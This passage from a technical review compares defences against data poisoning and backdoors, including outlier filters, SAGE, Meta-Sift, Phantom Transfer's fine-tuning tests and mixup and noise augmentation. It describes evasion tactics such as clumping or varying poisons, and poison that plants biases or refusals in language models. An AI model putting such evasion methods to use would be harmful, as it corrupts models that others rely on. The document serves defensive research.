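Deep k-NN made hardly any difference here, though it was nearly perfect in its own tests. EPIC did best, but Yang and colleagues designed it with this kind of attack in mind, while spectral signatures and activation clustering were meant for backdoors. With 200 epochs of training, the attack's success rate rose to 45% without a defence, but only 2.3% with EPIC. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also works through gradients. It cut that attack's success rate from 79% to 12% and lowered the model's accuracy by six points.

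### Poison made to look ordinary

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on a backdoor whose poisoned pictures have correct class labels and no visible trigger. The experimenters specified which class contained poison and let the filter flag 135 pictures from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. The filter found no poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, and nearly half of them for only one pair. Picking 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned pictures and the clean pictures of the target class are barely separated in the embedding space.

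Geiping and colleagues had a similar result in 2020 when they tried an outlier filter on their own attack. They poisoned 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, all in one class, and averaged six runs. When the filter deleted 10% of the class, it removed 248 poisoned pictures, compared with 200 expected from random deletion. At 20%, the figures were 467 and 400. The filter did somewhat better than random deletion, but at least three-quarters of the poison stayed in the data. The test was severe in one respect, because two-fifths of the class was poison and so helped to define what looked normal.

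The most systematic attack on such filters is older. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five rules for deleting suspicious examples:

- distance from the centre of the example's class;
- distance from that centre along the line between the two classes;
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example;
- distance from the main directions in which the data vary;
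- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class, so the defender could have removed all of it. The filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but not the attacks they designed themselves. Those raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% on a dataset of Enron emails, and raised the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. They counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage whichever of the five rules the defender used.

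Koh and colleagues got poison past these filters in two ways. They placed it in a few tight clumps, because an example with several close companions doesn't look isolated. This defeats rules that a handful of points can sway, such as those based on distance to the nearest neighbours. Rules based on the centre of a class are harder to sway, so for those they searched for the most damaging poison among examples the rule would accept. They also prove that, for common linear classifiers, two distinct poisoned points (repeated as needed) can do as much damage as a more varied set of the same size, provided the set of acceptable examples stays fixed and is convex for each class.

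Their attacker was unusually well informed, knowing the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. The attacker aimed to raise the error on all inputs, and the models were linear, so the numbers don't carry over to a backdoor in a deep network. Some of the poisoned text might also have looked odd to a human reader. Still, outlier detectors work best on errors that arise independently, and an attacker can coordinate the poison.

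Clumping poisoned examples together is also the obvious way to evade EPIC, which deletes only isolated examples. Yang and colleagues argue that poison with similar gradients would take a lot of computation to make and perhaps be less effective, but they leave part of the question to future work. A clump large enough to escape EPIC might also be easier for activation clustering to find. No single filter catches both isolated and clumped poison, and running several would produce more false positives.

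### Defences that start from trusted examples

With a clean reference set, the defender can measure what normal data look like instead of guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest using trusted data to find the silhouette score a clean class should have. Other defences use the set to repair a network that has already learned the poison. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the network put clean pictures into one class when it is pasted onto them, since this pattern may be the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse then pastes the pattern onto some of the trusted pictures and trains the network to classify them correctly. Another method Chen and colleagues describe removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, and stops when accuracy on the trusted set has fallen too far.

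The amount of trusted data these methods assume varies widely. Some need only 100 images, while Chen and colleagues cite defences for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that assume 10,000 to 60,000 trusted examples. The whole MNIST training set has 60,000 examples, so a defender with that much trusted data could train on it directly.

The size of a reference set is less of a problem than its purity. Zeng and colleagues put some poison into the reference sets used by five defences. Frequency Detector flags poisoned images, MNTD judges whether a trained network contains a backdoor, and Neural Cleanse and I-BAU try to remove backdoors. MW-Net gives less weight to training examples with wrong class labels.

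| Defence | Measure | With a clean set | With poison in the set | Poison added | No defence, or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Recall | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 | 50% |
| MNTD | AUROC | 99.9% | 62.8% | 10 of 1,000 | 50% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 | 97.4% |
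| MW-Net | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 | 70.0% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic decline with less than 1% of poison in the set, but their figures show that only for I-BAU. Two of the other defences failed at exactly 1% and Neural Cleanse at 3%, while MW-Net lost less than ten points of accuracy with a fifth of its set mislabelled. The table gives only one level of contamination for each defence, so they may begin to fail at lower levels.

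The reason for the failure is clearest in the two repair methods, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, which retrain the network on trusted pictures to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. A poisoned picture in the trusted set carries the real trigger and the attacker's label, so retraining on it restores the link. I-BAU fails with less poison than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues think this is because it pastes its pattern onto fewer of the trusted pictures.

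### Whether people can find clean examples

A defender whose data all come from the open web has no trusted source to draw on, but could have people check a sample. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each set with 10% poison from a different attack, and gave each set to a different group of three annotators. The annotators saw each picture with its class label and judged whether it was clean and correctly labelled.

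The annotators did fairly well when the attacker had changed the class labels. They missed about 8% of the poison when only the labels were wrong, and about 11% on average across ten attacks that altered both pictures and labels. Across the five clean-label attacks, they missed more than 86%, whereas flagging a tenth of the pictures at random would have missed 90%. They also rejected 9% of the clean pictures.

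Even the better results leave too much poison in the data. Suppose a defender starts with 900 clean and 100 poisoned pictures and keeps those the annotators approve. If the annotators miss 11% of the poisoned pictures and reject 9% of the clean ones, the approved set holds about 819 clean pictures and 11 poisoned ones. That is 1.3% poison, more than it took to disable three of the five defences. With a clean-label attack, the approved set would be about 9.5% poison, barely below the original 10%.

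CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, and Zeng and colleagues say they did not test how resolution affects the result. People might spot more in larger pictures, although the altered ImageNet pictures of Labradors are hard to tell from the originals even side by side.

### Sifting out a clean set automatically

A filter that misses some of the poison might still find some examples that are certainly clean. This is easier in one way, because a defence may need less than 1% of the data as its reference set, so the defender can pass over most of the clean examples. But almost none of the examples it picks can be poisoned. Zeng and colleagues tested five outlier scores in reverse, using each to choose the 100 least suspicious pictures from each class of CIFAR-10, and measured what share of the pictures chosen from the attacked class was clean.

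The results were poor and inconsistent. Against the clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues, selecting data by the scores used in spectral signatures gave a set that was 87% clean, compared with 90% for random selection. The scores did better against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, giving a set that was 94% clean. Another method reconstructs a typical picture of each class from the trained network and selects the pictures closest to it. Against Narcissus, all 100 pictures it selected were poisoned, presumably because the reconstructed picture included the trigger.

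Zeng and colleagues therefore built Meta-Sift on a different idea. If a model learns only from clean data, it should do badly on poison. So they look for the split of the dataset $D$ into a training part $B$ and a remainder that makes a model trained on $B$ do as badly as possible on the remainder:

$$B^* = \arg\max_B \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z).$$

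Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example, and $\theta^*(B)$ is the weights the model learns from $B$. The part $B$ must contain at least half of the data, with equal numbers of examples from each class. The minimum size reflects an assumption that most of the data are clean, since otherwise $B$ could equally be the poison.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 showing how strongly it belongs in $B$. A small second network, with about 100 nodes, calculates the weight from the example's loss. Meta-Sift first trains the main model on all the data for one epoch. It then takes a trial training step with the current weights, checks how the model's losses change, adjusts the second network to increase the loss on the low-weight examples, and repeats the training step with the new weights. To reduce the effect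 of chance, Zeng and colleagues run the procedure several times with different random seeds, score randomly perturbed copies of the pictures and combine the results. The examples with the highest weights in each class form the reference set.

The Meta-Sift paper tests the method on four benchmark datasets under twelve attack settings, and reports selections with no poison under a wide range of attacks. Defences that used these selections did at least as well as they did with randomly chosen clean examples. Meta-Sift is also far faster than outlier scores that need a fully trained network, since training that network on CIFAR-10 took about an hour and a half before any scoring began.

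Meta-Sift lets people who have no clean set use clean-set defences, and it needs no poison labels. It still assumes that a model trained on clean data will get the poison wrong. A model trained on pictures of bareheaded cats would probably still recognise the cats in computer-generated hats that Khaddaj and colleagues used as a backdoor, so nothing would push those pictures out of $B$.

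## Filtering training data with verified examples of poison

A defender sometimes learns that particular training examples are poison, for instance while investigating a model that has misbehaved. Deleting those examples and retraining is seldom enough. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) examines the case where developers discover manipulated data after training but have found only part of it. Retraining without the known examples did not restore accuracy on the affected inputs unless the developers had found nearly all of the manipulated data. The exception was a method called SSD, which counteracted a simple backdoor from a partial list. A few poison labels are therefore most useful if they help find the remaining poison, and the paper leaves open how to do that.

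Han and colleagues argue that verified poison is more informative than clean examples because it marks the region where the rest of the poison probably lies. But a defender will have very few such examples, and a classifier trained directly on two dozen pictures would memorise them. Training it on an existing network's embeddings doesn't solve this, because clean-label poison differs from clean data only in fine detail, and an embedding that keeps such detail has too many dimensions for two dozen examples to determine the boundary between poison and clean data.

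### A vote among 22 pictures

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids the problem by not fitting anything to the verified examples. It first trains a network, the feature extractor, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes that is separate from the data under attack. Each training step takes 800 pictures and splits them into four groups of 200, with two pictures per class in each group. Each group takes a turn as the reference, and the network predicts the classes of the other 600 pictures by a vote among the reference pictures. Reference pictures that are more similar to the one being classified count for more in the vote.

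The vote is right only if pictures of the same class have similar embeddings, so training pushes the network to produce such embeddings. The network also learns a scale, $\tau$, that determines how much more weight the most similar pictures get in the vote.

The defender then freezes the network and reuses the vote, with verified examples as the reference group and poison labels in place of class labels. On CIFAR-10 the verified set has 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisons from the class whose pictures the attacker altered. For every other picture $i$ in the training set, SAGE computes

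$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau \cdot \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j))\, g_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau \cdot \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j))},$$

where $j$ runs over the 22 verified pictures, $z$ is a picture's embedding, sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean picture. SAGE deletes the picture if $\hat{g}_i$ is at least 0.5.

Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to every clean picture. Its score is

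$$\hat{g} = \frac{2e^{13 \times 0.9}}{2e^{13 \times 0.9} + 20e^{13 \times 0.6}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10e^{-3.9}} \approx 0.83,$$

so SAGE deletes it, even though there are ten times as many clean voters. If the similarity to the poisons were 0.75 instead of 0.9, the score would drop to about 0.41 and the picture would stay. In this simplified case, a picture has to be closer to the poisons than to the clean examples by at least $\ln(10)/13$, or about 0.18.

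The outcome is sensitive to the scale. The paper's appendix reports a learned value of about 13 in one experiment and 3.5 in another, apparently with the same configuration. At 3.5, the first picture would score only 0.22, so SAGE would keep it.

Real pictures are not equally similar to all the clean examples. A picture of a dog usually lies closest to other dogs, so if the attacker has altered dogs, the vote on it is mostly between the two poisoned dogs and the two clean ones. This is why the clean examples need to cover every class. Twenty clean pictures drawn at random would include no dogs about one time in eight, and a harmless dog would then have only poisoned dogs to resemble. Han and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing clean examples. SAGE wrongly deleted roughly 200 clean pictures with a balanced set, and 1,500 to 2,200 with a random one. It also needed about five verified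 poisons instead of two to find a similar amount of poison. (Their main results show about 350 to 505 clean deletions for the same three attacks, so these counts are better as a comparison than as exact figures.)

### What SAGE finds and what it misses

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three clean-label attacks without triggers: those of Shafahi and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues, and Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target picture with poison in the embedding space. They ran each attack at three strengths, limiting changes to a pixel's value to 8, 16 or 22 steps. The table gives the lowest and highest average across these nine settings. EPIC has two rows because it behaves very differently when the defender adapts an existing network than when they train one from scratch.

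| Filter | Poisoned pictures caught, of 500 | Clean pictures removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15–100% |
| SAGE | 480–500 | 272–506 | 0–5% |
| Deep k-NN | 19–219 | 186–188 | 0–20% |
| EPIC, existing network | 374–481 | 8,736–8,863 | 0–15% |
| EPIC, from scratch | 57–60 | 19,347–20,115 | 5–10% |
| Meta-Sift | 24–105 | 895–976 | 15–60% |

SAGE removed 769 to 995 pictures, at most 2% of the dataset, and about half or more of them were poison. Its false-positive rate was between 0.6% and 1%. Since the poison and its verified examples came from a single class of 5,000 pictures, a filter that had only learned to recognise the class would have removed several thousand. The extractor must therefore detect some trace of the alteration, although its training data contained no poisoned pictures.

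None of the other filters combined high recall with few deletions. Deep k-NN, which had caught nearly all the poison in its own tests, found less than half here. EPIC found most of the poison when the defender adapted an existing network, but it deleted nearly a fifth of the data. Meta-Sift is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was designed to pick out a small set of clean pictures. Han and colleagues turned it into a filter by deleting the 1,000 pictures it ranked lowest.

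The attack success rates are harder to interpret than the counts. Against the attack of Geiping and colleagues, Deep k-NN caught only 19 of the 500 poisoned pictures at the lowest strength, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%. Deleting 205 of 50,000 pictures could hardly have lowered accuracy by five points, and accuracy fell by a similar amount with every other filter used against this attack. The defended and undefended networks were therefore probably trained differently in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack. Retraining in the same way without deleting anything would show how much of the improvement comes from the filters.

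SAGE did less well against backdoors. The next table gives the attack success rates when 1% of the training data was poison. The three "Wicked" attacks use known triggers but carefully choose which pictures to put them on. SPECTRE refines the spectral signatures method. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean pictures, which make it hard for the network to fit anything except the poison.

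| Filter | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% |

Three filters that use no verified poison beat SAGE on Narcissus, though they lowered clean accuracy by one to three points more than SAGE did. SAGE was clearly better than these three on the other attacks, but the backdoor still worked on 27% to 46% of triggered pictures, which is a serious problem. Only FLARE achieved lower rates on those attacks, and it left a classifier that was wrong about half the time.

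On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE had the best result, catching 126 of the 250 poisoned images. Deep k-NN caught 78, and EPIC caught 87 while deleting 40% of the dataset.

### Poison that differs from the verified examples

In all of these tests, Han and colleagues took the two verified poisons from the dataset they were about to clean, so the verified and hidden poisons came from the same attack, at the same strength and from the same class. This reasonably models a defender who has caught part of an attack and wants to find the rest, but it doesn't test unseen attacks. One could test those by giving SAGE two poisons made by the method of Shafahi and colleagues and checking whether it finds poisons made by the method of Geiping and colleagues.

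The tests also don't isolate the effect of the labels. Without any verified poison, the formula scores every picture zero, so nobody can run SAGE without poison labels and measure the difference. Its advantage over Deep k-NN or EPIC comes from the labels, the feature extractor and the voting rule together.

An attacker who knows about SAGE could try to make each poison less similar to the verified poisons, or more similar to the verified clean examples. Han and colleagues think this could be difficult, because the attacker may not have the feature extractor's weights and can't know which pictures the defender will verify, since that usually happens after the poisoning. They consider making the poisons differ from one another a more fundamental strategy. Two verified poisons would then be little help in identifying the other 498. The attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the extractor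 or the verified set, though each poison would probably be less effective. Han and colleagues did not test this strategy.

In the worked example, an attacker could get a poison past the filter by varying it enough to reduce its similarity to the verified ones from 0.9 to 0.75. The defender could respond by verifying a wider variety of poisons, but would first have to find them.

SAGE also depends on correct labels. If the defender mistakes a poison for a clean example, it counts towards keeping other poisons like it. The verified set is small enough to check carefully, but with only two clean examples per class, a single mistake could have a large effect. Han and colleagues did not measure this effect.

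### Labelled poison in text for language models

Developers fine-tune language models on pairs of instructions and answers, often written by other models or by strangers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against poison hidden in such pairs. The poison makes the model favour a target the attacker chose: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The attack success rate is the share of 50 questions, all variants of "Name your favourite...", that the model answers with the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

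The experiments gave defenders different amounts of knowledge. A basic defender suspected poisoning but did not know the target or the method. One of this defender's filters flagged examples with unusually frequent words. Another used a language model to look for suspicious themes in a sample of the data and then judge each example against them. A fully informed defender used the same two filters, but could compare word counts with a clean version of the dataset and give the language model a complete description of the attack.

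The basic filters removed between 0.1% and 5.1% of the poison, and the fully informed ones removed between 1.4% and 5.8%. The basic word filter also removed 3.6% of clean data and the basic judge 7.8%, so the basic filters were no better than deleting examples at random. After the informed judge filtered the data, the attack still succeeded on 48% of questions on average, compared with 56% when Draganov and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the data.

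The filters were reasonably well made. Both basic versions caught every poisoned example in an older backdoor attack that inserts a fixed trigger word, and informed judges caught all the poison in four other attacks.

In the most relevant test of poison labels, Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of clean data and of poison for each of the four targets. With 12,000 examples per class, they had thousands of times as many verified poisons as SAGE, all from the attack they were defending against. The classifier still assigned only 40% of held-out examples to the right one of five classes (the main text says about 30%), compared with 20% for guessing. They then deleted everything it did not classify as clean and trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the rest. The attack failed completely for Stalin, but for the other targets it still succeeded on many questions: 34% for Catholicism (down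 from 66% without a defence), 36% for the United Kingdom (from 46%) and 56% for Reagan (from 76%). Part of the improvement may come from having less data, since only 4,266 to 11,965 examples per target survived, from datasets built on 52,000 instructions.

A classifier with so many labels may do so badly because each example carries very little evidence. As an invented example, suppose a harmless phrase occurs in 50% of clean answers and 52% of poisoned ones. If half the data is poison, finding the phrase in an answer raises the chance that the answer is poisoned from 50% to only 51%. Over 10,000 answers, however, the difference is four standard errors, which is easy to detect, and a model trained on all of them may pick it up too. If poison works like this, a test of everything one contributor has supplied could detect poison that a filter for single examples can't. Draganov and colleagues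 say that the features responsible for the effect are still unknown.

Their test was harsh on filters that look for a suspicious minority, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, because the datasets consisted entirely of poison and left no clean majority for comparison. Most attackers control far less of the data. The attack also weakened as the poisoned share fell, unlike the backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. A defender with enough trustworthy data could therefore weaken the attack by diluting the poison, without having to find it.

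### Other tests on fine-tuning data

Filters also struggled in other experiments, where poison made up only a small part of the data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean mathematics problems and solutions. The poison makes the finished model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed. Furukawa and Oprea tried three detectors of unusual text (CVDD, DATE and SIK), each on the questions, the answers and both together. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of every example.

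They scored the filters by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poison:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

CVDD applied to the answers had the best F1, 0.378. It caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of what it flagged was poison. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text caught no poison. The language-model judge had an F1 of 0.024, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poison, slightly less than the share in the whole dataset. Its low score is unsurprising because the poisoned examples were well-written mathematics with no harmful content.

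None of these filters learned from labelled poison, but Furukawa and Oprea set the detectors to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true share of poison. Real defenders would not know that share, so they might do worse than 0.378.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, studied poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. They tried an existing filter that deletes the examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model fits worst during training, because models are expected to learn ordinary examples faster than poisoned ones. In a set of 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, deleting half of the data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random would have. Al Mamun and colleagues think the filter failed because the model already knew how to refuse, so refusing one more topic was easy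 to learn.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested detectors trained on labelled poison. These inspect a finished model's internal activity and try to recognise prompts that set off the planted behaviour, rather than cleaning the training data. The detectors were trained on 400 clean and 400 poisoned examples. Half of the poisoned examples were refusals to answer questions about men, and the other half contained a known trigger. On a model that refused questions about the Democratic Party, the detectors' F1 scores were between 0.09 and 0.23, compared with 0.98 or more on older attacks. The labels were nearly useless once the topic changed, even though they came from the same kind of attack.

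Results for program code are harder to interpret. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed poison to protect code owners who may not want others to train models on their code. The owner adds short statements that leave the program working but make it worse as training material. Anyone who wants to train on the code is then in the position of a defender trying to filter out poison.

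Xiao and colleagues trained a detector on 100,000 labelled examples, half of them poisoned. They found no usable cut-off, because settings that caught more poison also flagged clean code, with false-positive rates of up to 100%. This is surprising with so many labels. The reported accuracy of 10% is also puzzling, because flagging everything in an evenly split test set would give 50%. A fault in the detector or its training might explain these results just as well as a property of the poison would. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that their poison is undetectable.

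Filters that did not use poison labels caught some of the poison but also deleted much of the clean code. When 10% of the code was poisoned, activation clustering caught 72% of the poison and deleted 42% of the clean code, leaving a dataset that was still 5.1% poison. DeCoMa, a filter designed to find hidden marks in code, caught 54% of the poison and deleted 43% of the clean code, so the poisoned share fell only to 8.2%.

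### When poison labels are worth having

The experiments suggest that labels help when each poisoned example contains enough evidence to identify it as poison and the verified examples resemble the hidden ones. Both conditions held for SAGE on CIFAR-10, where two labels were enough. The first did not hold in *Phantom Transfer*, where even thousands of labels were not enough. The second did not hold for the refusal detectors, because their labels described the wrong topic. More labels could help there, but only if they covered the topic the attacker had chosen.

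Some poison is detectable without labels. TraceGuard, from Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, filters collections of pictures with captions or other text. It rests on the idea that a small amount of poison has to push the model repeatedly in the same direction, and that this leaves patterns across the collection even when every single pair looks plausible. One of its six measures takes the $k$ pictures most similar to picture $i$ and averages how well their captions match its own:

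$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_j),$$

where $N(i)$ is that group of neighbouring pictures and $t$ is the embedding of a caption. A picture of a dog with a caption about a fish would score low, because the captions of similar pictures are about dogs. Other measures count repeated phrases, or check whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. TraceGuard ranks the pairs in five ways using these measures and looks for those near the top of several rankings. It sets the share to delete from the data, without knowing how much poison there is.

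Across 19 combinations of attack and model, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. That recall is as good as SAGE's on CIFAR-10, but the false-positive rate is at least five times as high. The comparison is loose because the data and attacks were different, but labels may mainly reduce the number of clean examples a filter deletes. Li and colleagues also report that TraceGuard missed poison from attackers who knew how it worked, and deleted data from collections that contained no poison.

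Poison labels also take work to obtain. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one picture in a hundred was poisoned, so an expert who never made a mistake would have to examine about 200 pictures to find two poisoned ones. Annotators as error-prone as those in the study by Zeng and colleagues would have to examine about 1,400, and would also mistakenly flag nearly 130 clean ones. If 250 documents in 10 million were poisoned, the perfect expert would have to read about 80,000 to find two.

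Few builders would do this as a routine check. It takes much less work after an incident, when investigators can start from a misbehaving model or a suspicious contributor. The poison they confirm then comes from the attack they want to clean up, as it does in SAGE's tests.

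## Data augmentation during training

Data augmentation keeps all the data and alters the examples during training to weaken any poison among them, so unlike filtering, it doesn't require deciding which examples are poisoned. People who build image classifiers already crop and mirror pictures at random so that the network learns what cats look like instead of memorising particular photographs.

Some augmentations, such as blending images or adding noise, treat every example alike and are not modelled on any attack. Others simulate an attack on the training data and train the network to resist it, which requires the defender to guess what the attacker will do.

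### Blending and cutting pictures

Mixup trains the network on averages of pictures. In its simplest form, a blend of $k$ pictures $x_i$ with class labels $y_i$ is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i,$$

so an equal blend of a dog and a fish has the label "half dog, half fish".

Mixup trains a network on blends of pictures, which weakens the poison in each picture but spreads it across more of the training data. If an attacker has brightened one pixel of a dog picture by 16 steps, the change shrinks to 8 steps in an equal blend of two pictures and to 4 steps in a blend of four. But if 1% of the pictures are poisoned, about 4% of the four-way blends contain a poisoned picture at a quarter of the strength, so the total perturbation stays the same. Dilution alone therefore doesn't explain why mixup would work. A likelier reason is that the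 attacker tuned the perturbation to one picture, and three other pictures now lie on top of it. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, add that a targeted attack needs the network to classify a small, irregular region around the target picture differently from its surroundings. Mixup trains the network to change its answer gradually between pictures, which makes such regions harder to form.

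They also tested three related methods. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle in each picture. CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another picture and mixes the two pictures' labels in proportion to area. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each picture and trains on the copy with the highest loss. In these tests, it used four copies altered with cutout.

The attack was Witches' Brew, which Geiping and colleagues used on the Labradors. It poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The attack success rate is the share of 20 runs in which the network gave one chosen picture the attacker's label. For the adaptive attack, the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation the defender used.

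| Augmentation | ASR, basic attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops and flips | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

These figures show an accuracy trade-off, contrary to the paper's title. The two methods that nearly stopped the basic attack lowered accuracy by five to six points, and the three that lowered it by less than a point let the attack succeed in about half of the runs or more. An attacker who knew about four-way mixup also recovered much of the lost success, and only MaxUp remained reasonably effective.

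CutMix did much better against backdoors. In a follow-up paper, *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) put a small patch on a tenth of the training pictures in one class. Without a defence, the network assigned 46% of patched pictures from another class to the poisoned class. The rate fell to 24% with mixup and 7% with CutMix, which also raised clean accuracy from 94.3% to 95.1%.

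When every picture in the class carried the patch, mixup had no effect and the attack succeeded almost every time. CutMix lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 14%. A mixup blend always contains a faint copy of the patch and part of the class label, so the network can still connect the two. CutMix often removes the patch, so the network has to learn from the rest of the picture. An outlier filter would have no clean pictures in the class to use for comparison.

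Results on other attacks varied. Mixup and CutMix both reduced the success rate of the attack by Shafahi and colleagues from 80% to 5%. Against Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with poison in the embedding space, mixup reduced the success rate only from 95% to 70%, and CutMix reduced it to 50%. On ImageNet, Witches' Brew succeeded in nine of ten runs without a defence and in three of ten with four-way mixup.

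Neither paper reports how long the methods take, but they require only a small change to the training code. Unlike many filters, they don't require the defender to train a network on the suspect data and then retrain from scratch.

### Adding noise

*DP-InstaHide* also describes a method of that name, which blends the pictures and then adds random noise. Its purpose is to give a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in at most one example, and let $M$ be the random procedure that alters them. The procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes $U$,

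$$P[M(D) \in U] \le e^{\epsilon}\,P[M(D') \in U] + \delta.$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no single example, poisoned or not, can change the result much. Borgnia and colleagues prove that blending $k$ images before adding the noise makes $\epsilon$ at least $k$ times smaller than adding the same noise without blending.

The guarantee weakens as the attacker adds poison, because $\epsilon$ counts once for each changed example. As an invented case, take $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0$ and 500 poisoned pictures. The poison could then multiply the chance of the attacker's result by up to $e^5$, or about 148, which rules out very little. With four-way blending the factor would be $e^{1.25}$, about 3.5, which is a useful limit if the result was unlikely to begin with. But so small an $\epsilon$ would probably need enough noise to damage accuracy. (Methods that vote over models trained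 on separate parts of the data offer another kind of guarantee.)

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, tried to get the protection of heavy noise without losing as much accuracy. They observed that carefully tuned poison is fragile: a slight change to the picture greatly alters how it pushes the network's weights. So their defence perturbs each picture as far as it can without confusing the network. After five epochs of training, it looks for noise $\nu_i$ for each picture $x_i$ such that

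$$\nu_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \nu \rVert_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{KL}\big(f(x_i + \nu) \,\Vert\, f(x_i)\big) - \lambda \lVert \nu \rVert_2.$$

The first term measures how much the noise changes the network's class probabilities $f$, and the second rewards larger noise. The cap $\zeta$ keeps every pixel within 16 steps of its original value. The defence adds this "friendly" noise for the rest of training, together with new random noise in every epoch.

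Liu and colleagues tested Friendly Noise against Witches' Brew on 20 datasets. The attack succeeded on 75% of them without a defence and on none with Friendly Noise, which lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. Friendly Noise also reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, the gradient-based backdoor attack, from 83% to 22%, whereas the strong augmentation of Borgnia and colleagues reduced it only to 70%. When Liu and colleagues adapted Sleeper Agent to Friendly Noise, it succeeded about 31% of the time, a rise within the margin of error.

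The defence reduced clean accuracy much more, from 92% to 79%, when Liu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The attack of Shafahi and colleagues still succeeded 30% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 35%, down from 100% for both.

A control experiment in the friendly-noise paper raises doubts about the value of the friendly noise. Random noise drawn uniformly from a range of 32 steps in either direction stopped Witches' Brew on all 20 datasets by itself, with 91.6% accuracy, and the full method did no better. When the random noise came from two other distributions, adding friendly noise saved about two points of accuracy. Choosing the settings for either version may again require a known attack.

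### Noise guided by trusted pictures

HINT, from Van, Carey and Wu (2023), in *HINT*, alters only the pictures that matter most to the network's performance. It judges this with a validation set of 1,000 pictures, using influence functions, which estimate how a small change to a training example would affect the finished model without retraining it. For a training picture $z$ with pixels $x$, the effect of changing each pixel on the validation loss is approximately

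$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(D_{val}, \theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, l(z, \theta).$$

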